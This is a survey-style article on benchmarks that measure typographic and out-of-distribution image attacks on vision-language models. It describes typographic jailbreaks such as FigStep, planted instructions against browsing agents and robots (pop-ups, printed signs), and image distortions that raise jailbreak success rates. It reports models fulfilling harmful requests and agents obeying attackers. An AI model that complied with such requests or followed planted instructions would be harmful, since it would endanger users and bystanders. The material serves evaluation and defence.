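# Safety benchmarks for typographic and out-of-distribution image attacks on vision-language models

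## How vision-language models process images and learn to refuse

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read receipts, explain charts, transcribe documents and operate software from screenshots. Developers give the models safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request despite that training.

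A common argument holds that the safety training of these models consists mostly of text, that harmful requests delivered through images therefore get past it, and that no adequate benchmark measures the problem. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) make the second claim in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, writing that "text-based safety training does not automatically generalize to harmful intent conveyed visually". Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey of 88 works, describe safety training as commonly strongest for text. Some of the argument's three claims could be true while others are false. For example, images might get past safety training that includes plenty of images, and a good benchmark might exist for a problem that nobody has solved.

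### From pixels to an answer

Most vision-language models have a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers), and a language model, which produces the answer. A connector maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a small example of the first step, which converts an image into tokens, the units in which a language model takes in its input. A text token is usually a word or a piece of one. In the example, software resizes an image to 96 by 192 pixels and cuts it into 72 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder computes a vector for each patch, taking the other patches into account. The model then merges each three-by-three block of vectors into one, leaving eight vectors as the image's tokens.

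Gemma 4 can be set to use at most 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens per image, and each token covers a square of 48 by 48 pixels. At the lowest setting, the model works from at most about 161,000 pixels, roughly a 400 by 400 square, however large the original was. Shrinking an image to fit this limit can erase small print before the language model receives any input.

Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, describe a Microsoft model in which a small network projects the encoder's output into the vector space that the language model uses for words. The model places the resulting "soft" tokens among the tokens of the user's typed text. A text token comes from a fixed vocabulary, whereas a soft token can be almost any vector. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same process in Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model. The image vectors enter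 the language model's context like those of any other token, and the language model uses both the image and the text as it writes its answer one token at a time. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that developers leave the visual tokens out of the training objective, so the model learns to predict text from images and earlier text but not to predict images.

A vision-language model can process an image without transcribing the words in it, so a filter that checks only the typed text will miss them. The language model also receives different vectors for a word in an image than for the same word typed as text, and it treats the two alike only to the extent that it learned to during training.

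Developers typically load a pretrained vision encoder and train a new connector for each language model, according to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B* report. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) contrasts these designs with "native" ones, which learn from images and text within a single system. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists several recent models whose base training included images, among them DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3, whose developers trained the vision encoder from scratch. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 replaces a 550-million-parameter vision encoder with a single matrix multiplication that has 35 million parameters.

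"Native" is a loose term. Google DeepMind applies it to the whole Gemma 4 family, including the versions with a frozen encoder, whose weights stay fixed while the rest of the model trains. It is more informative to know whether a model's encoder was pretrained and when images were added to the training, but neither detail shows what data was used to train the model to refuse.

### Learning to read and learning to refuse

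Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model acquires its general abilities, including recognising objects and reading text in pictures. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the scale of this phase for a later Alibaba model family. The developers first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text-recognition data. They then trained the whole model on roughly a trillion tokens, another trillion with longer inputs, and a final 100 billion with very long ones. To teach the model to read text, they collected 30 million image samples and synthesised about 30 million more in further languages. They also gathered some 7 million PDFs and other documents.

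Safety training examples typically pair a harmful request with a refusal. Others pair a helpful answer with a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, to keep the model from refusing such requests, an error called over-refusal.

Microsoft's figures show how the two phases compare in size. Aneja and colleagues used 2.0 million samples to train the connector, then 62.8 million to train the whole model on tasks that included reading text in images. A third stage used 3.2 million samples, under 5 percent of the total. Dedicated safety data came in only at this stage, alongside long documents and tasks with several images. (Microsoft calls the second stage "instruction tuning", so the names of stages are a poor guide to what a model learns in them.)

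The Qwen3-VL report describes no step that teaches refusal in its account of the later training stages. It does mention a filter that discards question-and-answer pairs that could generate harmful content. Such a filter keeps a model from imitating harmful answers but doesn't show it how to respond when someone asks for one. The training may have included a refusal step that the report omits.

The two phases use different data partly because examples for reading images are easier to get than examples of refusals. The web supplies captioned pictures and scanned pages in bulk, and software can generate unlimited reading exercises by rendering text as images. Nobody publishes refusals of harmful pictures in bulk, so someone has to write or generate each request, make the image and decide on the right response. In models that join an image encoder to a language model, the language model may also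 have learned to refuse typed requests before it received any images. Microsoft, for instance, started from Phi-4-Reasoning, an existing text model.

A model could therefore learn to read from tens of millions of images and learn to refuse mainly from typed text. Its refusals may still work on images, because the same language model handles both text and image tokens, and what it learns from one may carry over to the other. When the Qwen3-VL developers fine-tuned the language model on text alone, using the outputs of a stronger model, its reasoning improved on tasks with images as well. If refusal carried over as readily as reasoning, relying mostly on text for safety training would do little harm, but only tests on actual models can show whether it does.

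### The parts of a safety benchmark

A safety benchmark consists of a set of harmful requests, a way of delivering them, a judge and a score. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) documents all four in unusual detail for an industry consortium's test of eight models. The test covers only text, but an image benchmark needs the same four parts.

The consortium's 264 requests consist of 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, such as violent crime and breaches of privacy. To choose them, the team ran about 12,000 candidates through twelve models. It kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely, ranked them by how many models had answered safely, and had two people choose from the top 75 of each kind. The chosen requests can draw unsafe answers, but most models normally handle them well, so an attack has room to make the answers less safe.

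Less careful selection can put requests that aren't clearly harmful into a test set. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined ten requests about political activities that an earlier study had counted as harmful. Only one clearly broke the company policy at issue. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed, so a model that answered the other nine had not necessarily failed.

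Maple and colleagues sent each request once unchanged and once after transforming it with a jailbreak technique. An image benchmark might deliver the request through a photograph, a diagram or a typographic attack, which uses readable text inside an image. Sending the same request as plain text would then isolate the effect of the image. Microsoft's results show why this comparison is needed. In automated safety tests, Aneja and colleagues report a defect rate of 1.4 percent for text input and 4.5 percent for image input. Their safety section does not state that the two tests used the same requests, so the difference could come from a harder set of image requests.

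The judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful compliance. Azulay and colleagues had their judges sort answers into refusal, misunderstanding, partial compliance and compliance, and counted only the last as a successful attack. Maple and colleagues had each answer graded on two scales, one for whether it treats the harmful conduct as acceptable and one for whether it helps anyone carry it out. These grading choices can affect the measured success rate more than the attack does. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a trial that repeated harmful requests unchanged. The success rate was 100 percent when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50 percent when a language model graded the content of the answers. The researchers read the answers informally themselves and put the rate at 42 percent.

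The usual score is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests in a given form that the model fulfils, according to the judge. Suppose a tester puts 50 harmful requests into images and sends each one once, and the judge finds that the model fulfilled 12. The attack success rate is 12/50, or 24 percent. If the same 50 requests succeed only 4 times as plain text, or 8 percent, the image form has added 16 percentage points. With only 50 requests, chance alone could move the 24 percent by about 12 points in either direction.

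Judges also make mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

If the true rates of harmful answers are 24 percent for the image form and 8 percent for text, a judge that catches 90 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones will measure about 29 and 16 percent. The image form is three times as effective as text but appears less than twice as effective. The comparison is even less reliable if the judge errs differently on the two sets of answers, which is quite possible when a model misreads an image and gives a confused reply. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two models each have a true rate of 50 percent and the judge is 80 percent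 accurate on both, yet the models score 60 and 46 percent on average.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts per request. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, one attempt per request gives a rate of 5 percent. Twenty independent attempts, with a single success enough to count, give 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, even though the model is equally safe in both cases. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that used the best of 392 responses for one attack and a single response for the other.

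Maple and colleagues' main result is a 7.57-percentage-point rise in unsafe answers across all eight models, from 11.08 percent for plain requests to 18.65 percent under attack. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues do not treat this as proof of robustness, since those models may have failed to understand the transformed requests.

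### Two kinds of attacker

In all these tests, the attacker is the user, who wants help with a harmful act, sends the request in whatever form might work, and receives the answer. Safety training addresses this case, and a failure of that training is called a jailbreak.

In the other case, the user is the victim of a planted instruction, also called visual prompt injection, which is text that a third party places in an image so that the user's model obeys it. The image might be a web page, a product photograph or a scanned letter, and the user may have asked only for a summary. A survey by Jain and colleagues separates the two kinds of attack. Of the 65 works it characterises in full, 21 concern attacks on safety training and 14 concern attacks that override the user's or the system's instructions. The survey also describes a 2023 experiment in which Fu and colleagues altered images so that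 a model with access to software tools used ones the user had not asked for, such as a calendar.

A planted instruction can look harmless. A model could follow an instruction to recommend a certain product or forward a message without breaking any rule about harmful content. Refusal training therefore offers little protection, and an attack success rate computed over harmful requests would not include the failure. A test for planted instructions has to give the model a legitimate task from the user and an image from someone else, then check whose instructions the model followed. Tests of harmful requests and tests of planted instructions could both use a picture of a written sentence, so the picture alone does not determine what a benchmark measures.

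## What counts as a typographic attack

Researchers use the term "typographic attack" for three failures that share little besides readable text in the image. In a misreading, a written word makes the model misidentify what the picture shows. In a typographic jailbreak, the user renders a harmful request as an image and types neutral text alongside it. In a planted-instruction attack, the user is the victim of an instruction placed by someone else, which can appear on a screen, document or sign.

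| | Misreading | Typographic jailbreak | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the text | Anyone, with or without bad intent | The user | A third party |
| Who bears the harm | Whoever relies on the model's description | People whom the answer could help someone to hurt | The user, or people near a machine that the model controls |
| Correct behaviour | Identify the object despite the text | Refuse, as for the same request in typed form | Carry on with the user's task |
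| What counts as a successful attack | The model names the thing written instead of the thing shown | The judge finds that the answer fulfils the request | The model attempts or completes the planted task |

A model that ignores every planted instruction could still answer harmful requests that its user puts into images, and one that refuses all of those requests could still mistake an apple for an iPod because of a note stuck to it.

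### Misreading

The apple example comes from research on CLIP, a system OpenAI released in early 2021 that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. To classify a picture, a tester supplies a list of labels and picks the one with the highest score. Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder, but CLIP itself is not a vision-language model in the sense used here because it doesn't generate text.

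In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found units inside CLIP that respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. One responds to photographs of spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". Such units help CLIP recognise drawings and symbols as well as photographs, but they can also lead CLIP to mistake a written word for the object it names. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at the time that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the picture included a handwritten "iPod" note. OpenAI named these errors typographic attacks and noted that they require "no more technology than pen and paper".

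Goh and colleagues overlaid words on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, changing 7 to 8 percent of the pixels. They counted an attack as successful if the intended wrong class became the model's top answer and had not been the top answer before. The word "trash" made the model label 95.4 percent of the photographs as waste containers, "shark" made it label 62.2 percent as great white sharks, and "meow" made it label 46.5 percent as Siamese cats. The researchers had searched for words that worked well, so an arbitrary word would probably succeed less often.

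The "meow" result also shows that the text doesn't have to name the wrong answer. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* extends this to unrelated text and graphical symbols, which mislead models because certain words and brand marks often appear with certain things on the web. Misleading text like this still counts as a typographic attack, but a graphical symbol without lettering does not, even if it exploits the same weakness.

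Software added the words to those ImageNet pictures, whereas *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested handwriting in real scenes. Nine people photographed objects in homes, shops and streets, each next to a sticky note bearing an unrelated English word. The 1,162 photographs show 660 different objects and 206 words or phrases, some of them relevant to driving, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn". The researchers also made two edited versions of every photograph, one with the writing covered in the note's own colour and one with the word put back in a digital font. The covered version shows whether a model can identify the object without the word, so a drop in accuracy from that version to the original is due to the word.

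Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 CLIP-type matching models and 12 vision-language models. The vision-language models had to say what the picture showed, choosing between the object and the written word, which were presented in random order. With the writing covered, all 12 chose the object at least 97 percent of the time. With the handwriting visible, accuracy fell to 96.8 percent for GPT-4o, 91.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 84.7 percent for GPT-4o mini. It fell to 58.4 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.6, an open model. A LLaVA variant built on Llama 3 reached only 39.5 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so that model usually chose the written word over the object. The matching models lost 26 percentage points on average.

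Some of this weakness comes from the vision encoder. The LLaVA models all use an OpenAI CLIP encoder, which scored 33.9 percent when tested on its own as a matching model. Among matching models of one design, accuracy ranged from 68.4 to 91.8 percent depending on the images and captions used to train them. A model trained on one large web collection scored 88.7 percent. Another scored 71.2 percent after training only on the pairs from that collection that an OpenAI CLIP model had rated as good matches. CLIP may have given higher ratings to pictures that contain the words of their captions, which would train the next model to rely on writing too. Models that cut images into smaller patches also tended to do worse, while the size of a matching model made no noticeable difference.

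The language model can compensate for a weak encoder. LLaVA's 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions both scored about 58 percent, while the 34-billion-parameter version scored 84.9 percent with the same encoder. But larger models are not always more resistant. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one, and a 90-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than the largest LLaVA. Westerhoff and colleagues also tried replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that had resisted the notes better. They kept the rest of the training the same and saw no clear gain in resistance, and the model's general performance fell.

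*Dyslexify* traces the weakness in CLIP to particular attention heads, which pass information from the lettering to the vector that summarises the whole image. Switching these heads off improved performance on a typographic test by up to 22 percent, without any retraining. This kind of defence protects a model by making it less able to read text, which is a drawback because people want vision-language models to read receipts and forms.

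Handwritten tests are slow to make, and Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic images with digital lettering are a reliable substitute. The vision-language models' average accuracy on the two versions differed by only about two points. For a typical vision-language model, however, the handwritten and digital versions led to opposite outcomes on about 220 of the 1,162 photographs. Synthetic images can therefore give a fair idea of how susceptible a model is, but they are a poor guide to which real notes will mislead it.

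SCAM's two-option question makes scoring exact because no judge has to interpret the answer. But it also includes the misleading word as one of the typed options, which may make a model more likely to answer with it than if the user asked what the picture showed. Westerhoff and colleagues list their reliance on simple prompts as a central limitation.

### Typographic jailbreaks

A typographic jailbreak works only if the model reads the text correctly. *FigStep*, by Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), is an early study of this kind that later work on image attacks regularly cites. They had GPT-4 write 50 questions on each of ten topics restricted by the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, and checked all 500 by hand. They then reworded each question, rendered it as an image and sent it with a neutral typed text. They tested six open models from 2023, with language models of 7 or 13 billion parameters,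 so the results are not a guide to current systems.

On average, the attack succeeded for 82.5 percent of requests in image form and 44.8 percent when the original questions were typed. The researchers judged all the answers themselves. They sent each request five times and counted a success if any of the five answers was harmful, which raises the rates. In a smaller test with one attempt per request, the image attack succeeded 82 percent of the time on one LLaVA model but at most 60 percent on two others.

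The averages combine models that behaved very differently. MiniGPT-4 with Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused most typed requests, and its rate rose from 23.8 to 82.6 percent with images. With an early 13-billion-parameter version of the Vicuna language model, which had little safety training, MiniGPT-4's rate rose only from 83.4 to 85.2 percent. CogVLM's rate rose the most, from 8.2 to 87.0 percent, but it started low because the model coped badly with questions that came without an image, rather than because of good safety training. It often replied to these questions that the image contained no such information, and Gong and colleagues correctly counted those replies as harmless.

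The ten topics also differ in how much harm an answer could do. Three concern advice that people would normally get from a qualified expert, and MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 answered 67 percent of the typed requests on these. On the other seven, which include illegal activity, hate speech and malware, it answered 5 percent of requests when they were typed and 77 percent when they were in images, the study's clearest case of a model complying with requests in images that it refused as typed text.

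The attack changed the wording of the requests as well as putting them in images, so the typed questions were not a matched text version of it. Gong and colleagues separated the two effects on 50 of the requests, using three of the models.

| Form of the request | LLaVA 1.5 (13B) | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Full wording of the attack, all typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
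| Original question in an image, with a typed request to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| The attack, with the reworded request in an image | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The second and last rows contain the same information, so the difference between them (32, 60 and 82 percentage points for the three models) is the best estimate of what the image added. For LLaVA, nearly half of the total rise came from the wording. In the third row, the models seldom answered a harmful question that simply appeared in a picture, which matters for the common argument that images get past safety training because that training is mostly text. The attack worked by combining image and wording, and a benchmark that rendered its requests differently could have found the same models fairly safe.

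To find out why refusal failed, Gong and colleagues compared how the models represented harmful and harmless questions. They took questions on three topics, wrote harmless counterparts, and recorded each question's vector in the model's last layer. They then plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar vectors close together on a two-dimensional map. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the harmful and harmless points formed separate groups when the questions were typed but overlapped when the questions were in images. Gong and colleagues conclude that the models had learned what the images meant but had not learned to refuse harmful content in them.

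The plots fit that explanation but don't establish it. Points can overlap in a two-dimensional plot while remaining separable in the full vectors, and CogVLM showed no separation for any form of input, including typed text. A stronger test would change the internal representation and check whether the refusals came back.

In FigStep, the attack developed by Gong and colleagues, the text in the image and the typed text work together. Gong and colleagues contrast this with planted instructions, where the two texts are in a "power struggle".

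### Planted instructions

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes an attack in which someone plants instructions on a notice, label or sign for a robot's camera to read. But the experiments gave the text to the models directly, so they don't show whether a model would follow a command it had to read from an image. The researchers therefore regard their success rates as an upper limit.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests planted instructions on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software. Each of the 306 test cases gives the agent a harmless task from the user, such as finding the cheapest pair of glasses, and an imitation of a well-known service on which to do it. An attacker's command appears in a pop-up on the imitations of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, and in a message on the messaging and email services. About a quarter of the commands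 call for unauthorised actions such as changing files, a fifth are meant to obtain private information, and the rest combine the two. The agents worked in a controlled environment with mock personal data, so that the researchers could see what each command achieved.

The benchmark measures how often the agent starts the attacker's task (the attempted rate) and how often it finishes it (the success rate). Three language models classify each run from its record by majority vote. These votes matched human labels 98 percent of the time for attempts and 95 percent for completed tasks.

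The distinction matters because an agent can follow an attacker's instructions but fail to complete the task. GPT-4o attempted the planted task in 94.7 percent of the BBC cases and completed it in 49.1 percent. The attempted rate better measures whose instructions a model follows, and the success rate is closer to the harm the user would suffer. Success rates for four of the eight agents were as follows.

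| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, full computer access | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, full computer access | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser only | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser only | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

The same Claude model did far worse on the three websites as a browser agent than with access to the whole computer. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to Anthropic's defences against planted instructions, which only the computer-access version includes. But the two versions also ran on different test cases and received the pages in different forms. The computer-access agents work from screenshots, while browser agents can read the planted text in the page's underlying code, so the browser agents' very high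 rates may have little to do with images. The computer-access results are better evidence about images, although they too lack a matched text version.

The user's task also had a large effect. On the email service, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task in 96.7 percent of cases when the user asked for replies to messages, but in only 16.7 percent when the user asked for a summary. Replying already involves sending something, so a command to send data may have looked like part of the job. A benchmark built only from summary requests would have made this model seem much safer.

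Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, demonstrated the attack on machines that move. They tested signs against a simulated drone looking for an emergency landing site, a driving system shown photographs of real streets, a drone system that searches for particular objects, and a small robot car. In the best cases the signs succeeded 72.8 percent of the time against the landing drone, 81.8 percent against the driving system and 95.5 percent against the search system. For the robot car the figure was at least 87 percent. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes the car test, in which the researchers printed the signs, placed them in the halls of a university building and overrode the car's navigation. (The university gives 68.1 percent for the landing drone.)

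To reach these rates, Burbano and colleagues searched automatically for effective wording and then for an effective appearance. They assumed the attacker knew the system's standing instructions and could try signs on the model in advance. Simple signs often failed. Holding up the word "Proceed" didn't get the driving system to move off while pedestrians were crossing, but the same word on a sign with different colours did. A test with a few plain signs could therefore make a system look safe when a more persistent attacker would succeed.

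The 95.5 percent result belongs under another heading. According to The Decoder, it came from a drone that was searching for a police car and accepted a civilian car with "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" written on it. The text made the system misidentify an object, as the note on the apple did, but gave no command, so a model that had learned to ignore commands from strangers would still make this mistake. The name researchers give an attack is therefore a poor guide to what a test of it measures. Burbano and colleagues also describe their attack as a "cross-modal jailbreak", although the driver or drone operator has asked for nothing harmful.

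Some attacks combine two kinds. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) is about text that an attacker leaves in a robot's surroundings to make it harm people, destroy objects or damage itself. The robot should reject such a command both because it comes from a stranger and because the robot shouldn't help anyone do these things. If the robot doesn't act, a tester can't tell which reason explains it. Also testing a harmless command from the same stranger and the same harmful command from the user would separate the two reasons.

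### Hard cases

A model should obey the commands on some signs. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, give the example of a self-driving car that sees the same "TURN RIGHT" sign in three scenes. If the sign is in front of a roadblock, the car should follow it even if the user said to go straight on. If the sign is for a car park that the user doesn't want, the car should ignore it. If someone has put the sign at the edge of a cliff, obeying it would be disastrous.

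Chang and colleagues therefore tested seven models with both helpful and misleading text, in image-editing tasks and in household tasks for a robot. Helpful text might be a warning that the paint on a table is still wet, and misleading text might be an instruction to the robot to drop what it is holding. The researchers counted a model as following the text when its plan was closer to the instruction in the text than to the user's request. These are the rates at which four of the models followed the text without any added defence.

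| Model | Followed misleading text | Followed helpful text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% |

GPT-5 would get a perfect score on a benchmark with only misleading signs. A separate check confirmed that it could read the text, but it left nearly all of it out of its plans, including the warnings. GPT-4o followed more of the misleading text but also much more of the helpful text. When Chang and colleagues added a step to extract the text and another to judge whether to follow it, the rate at which GPT-5 followed helpful text rose to 97.0 percent, while its rate for misleading text stayed at zero. At least on this test, a model can therefore use helpful text and still resist misleading text.

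People can disagree about what counts as helpful, though. In the image-editing tasks, Chang and colleagues expect the model to obey a copyright warning or the words "Don't edit me" in a picture. But the user may own the picture or want to edit it in a way the law allows. A benchmark with both kinds of sign has to specify the right response to each scene in advance, and the sign's wording alone doesn't determine that response.

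Quoted text raises a similar problem. Suppose a tenant photographs a threatening letter and asks a model to transcribe it for the police. The image contains a threat, but nobody is attacking the model, so the model should transcribe the letter faithfully, and refusing would be over-refusal. If the tenant instead asked for a more frightening version to send back, the request would be harmful, and part of it would be in the image. If the letter also told AI assistants to delete the tenant's other files, that line would be a planted instruction, which the model should transcribe with the rest but not follow.

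The photograph could be almost the same in each version, so a filter that examines only the words in the image can't separate them. A judge that checks only for threatening language in the answer would wrongly count the faithful transcription as a successful attack. The judge also needs the user's request and, when the model is an agent, a record of its actions.

A harmful word on a book cover is a simpler case. If a user photographs a crime novel with "murder" in the title and asks who wrote it, the model should name the author. Refusing would be over-refusal, and describing the book as a weapon would be a misreading, even though no one tried to mislead the model. Unlike the false note on the apple, the title on the cover is true and is the best evidence of what the book is. This reveals a gap in tests like SCAM, where every word is unrelated to the object beside it. A model that ignored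 all writing could get a perfect score on SCAM and still be unable to name the novel's author.

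## What out-of-distribution means for an image

An image is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the examples in a given training set. The term has a definite meaning only when the training set is named, because an image can be rare in one set and common in another. Researchers often use the term for images made by shuffling the pieces of a picture, blending two pictures or replacing a photograph with a sketch. Like readable lettering, these changes can give a request a form that safety training may not have covered.

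### Naming the training set

Whether a sketch is out-of-distribution depends on the training set. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated the share of drawings, paintings and other "renditions" in two collections used to train image models. They labelled thousands of images by hand, trained classifiers on the labels and ran the classifiers on both collections. Renditions made up at least 0.4 percent of ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs, and at least 7.9 percent of LAION-200M, a set of about 200 million captioned images from the web. With a less strict threshold, the estimates are 1.2 and 13.9 percent. A sketch is therefore unusual relative to ImageNet, but a model trained on LAION-200M has some 16 million renditions to learn from.

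This difference can change what a test result means. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had a reputation for coping with styles of image outside its training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained new CLIP models on 57 million natural photographs from LAION. These models did noticeably worse on sketches and paintings. This means much of CLIP's earlier success came from having such images in its training data.

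Printed text is even more common. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on almost two billion images from LAION-2B, a larger web collection, and found text in 54.6 percent of them. The text appeared on posters, book covers, advertisements and presentation slides, among other things. A picture with words in it is therefore ordinary for a model pretrained on such data, but it may be unlike anything in the model's safety training data, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

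*Jailbroken* (2023), a study of text models, named this kind of gap "mismatched generalization", in which a model gains abilities in pretraining that its narrower safety training does not cover. For example, the models in the study could follow requests written in a computer encoding but often failed to refuse harmful requests written that way. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to images and notes that safety training coverage varies with the type of input. On this account, the images of concern are those that resemble the pretraining data but not the safety training data.

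To make "close" and "far" exact, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, define the distance between an input x and a data set D as

dist(x, D) = the smallest value, over all examples z in D, of 1 − cos(φ(x), φ(z)).

Here φ(x) is the vector that a fixed encoder computes for x, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2. Because the formula uses only the nearest example, a single similar image among billions makes the distance small. The distance can therefore be used to tell whether a data set contains similar images, but not how common they are. For closed models, nobody outside the company can compute the distance to the safety data, and Zhou and colleagues call their description of those data a conceptual approximation.

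A pencil sketch of a dog is an easy case because it is unusual for ImageNet and ordinary for LAION. A collage is harder because each piece may be a normal photograph while the arrangement is rare, so the answer depends on whether the encoder's vector reflects the pieces or the arrangement. Mayilvahanan and colleagues put collages in an "ambiguous" class, along with images that are mostly text and any image on which their classifiers disagreed. That class contained 25 percent of LAION-200M at the normal threshold and 64 percent at the strict one, so even a simple division into photographs and renditions leaves out a large part of the web.

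A page of unusual type can be partly familiar to a model. The model has probably seen plenty of lettering in pretraining, if not this typeface, and it may have learned to refuse the same request when typed. If the developer adds similar pages to the safety training, the same page is no longer out-of-distribution for the next version of the model.

If a model's safety training consists only of typed text, all three images are out-of-distribution, but so is an ordinary holiday photo. Calling an image out-of-distribution is therefore not enough to explain why a model refuses a request with one picture and fulfils it with another. Explaining that would require knowing how far each picture is from the safety training data, or in what respect it differs.

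Some researchers measure how out-of-distribution an image is without reference to any training set. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective MLLM Jailbreaking Through Balanced On-Topicness and OOD-Intensity*, have a model summarize an image in one sentence and compare that sentence with the harmful request. The image's "OOD-intensity" is higher when the two are less similar. A sharp photograph of a kitten would score high when paired with a request about fraud, even if the training data contained many kittens. The score shows whether another model can recover the request from the image, so it is closer to a measure of comprehension than of distance from the training data.

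### The Unicorn benchmark

*How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?* (Tu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early benchmark that tested unusual images and safety separately. It covered 20 open models and GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model with image input. The out-of-distribution part included OODCV-VQA, a set of 4,244 questions about photographs, which asked whether a certain object was present or how many there were. Most of the photographs showed objects that had an odd shape, pose or texture, were in unexpected surroundings or bad weather, or were partly hidden. For comparison, 663 of the questions were about ordinary images. Another set had 2,000 sketches with two yes-or-no questions each.

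Nearly all the open models correctly answered more than 90 percent of the yes-or-no questions about the photographs. They scored only about 31 to 66 percent on counting, and many had trouble with the sketches. Tu and colleagues concluded that models cope well with unusual images unless the images contain little visual information.

The yes-or-no scores only weakly support that conclusion, because the correct answer to every question was yes. A model called PandaGPT got all of them right. When Tu and colleagues reworded the questions so that the correct answer was always no, it got 2 percent right. They concluded that PandaGPT tended to say yes by default.

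The larger limitation for safety is that none of these questions asked for anything harmful. A refusal would have been a mistake, so the scores don't show whether a model still refuses a harmful request when the picture is unusual. The suite tested jailbreaks separately, using specially optimised images and typed attack strings. Models that recognise unusual images well could even be riskier, since a model has to understand a harmful request to fulfil it.

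### Why mild distortion works best

Zhou and colleagues tested unusual images with harmful requests. They found that jailbreaks tend to succeed most often when the distortion is mild, which they call the "weak-OOD" effect. They attribute this to distortion weakening refusal before it weakens comprehension.

The researchers distorted images by shuffling blocks of the picture, surrounding it with contrasting pictures or blending it with another picture. For the shuffling test, they used 200 requests from MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with matching images, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. Against GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 47.5 percent with intact images, 60.5 percent with the mildest shuffling and 38.0 percent with the strongest. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with corresponding rates of 50.5, 64.0 and 42.5 percent. For Doubao 1.6, a ByteDance model, the rates were 57.5,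 62.0 and 43.5 percent. With 200 requests, each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so Doubao's 4.5-point rise under mild shuffling could be due to chance.

The other two kinds of distortion also worked best at medium strength in most cases. On GPT-4.1, adding random noise, compressing the image and shifting it sideways turned some refusals into successful attacks as well, while rotating it had less effect.

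#### The formula

Zhou and colleagues break the success rate into three factors:

A(s) = I(s) × [1 − r(s)] × q(s)

- s is the strength of the distortion, with 0 for an intact image.
- A(s) is the probability that the model fulfils the harmful request.
- I(s) is the probability that the model still understands enough of the harmful intent.
- r(s) is the probability that it refuses, given that it has understood.
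- q(s) is the probability that its answer fulfils the request, given that it has understood and has not refused.

The last factor is needed because a model can understand a request and not refuse it, yet still give no real help. In one case in the study, the model described the words in the image and explained what they meant.

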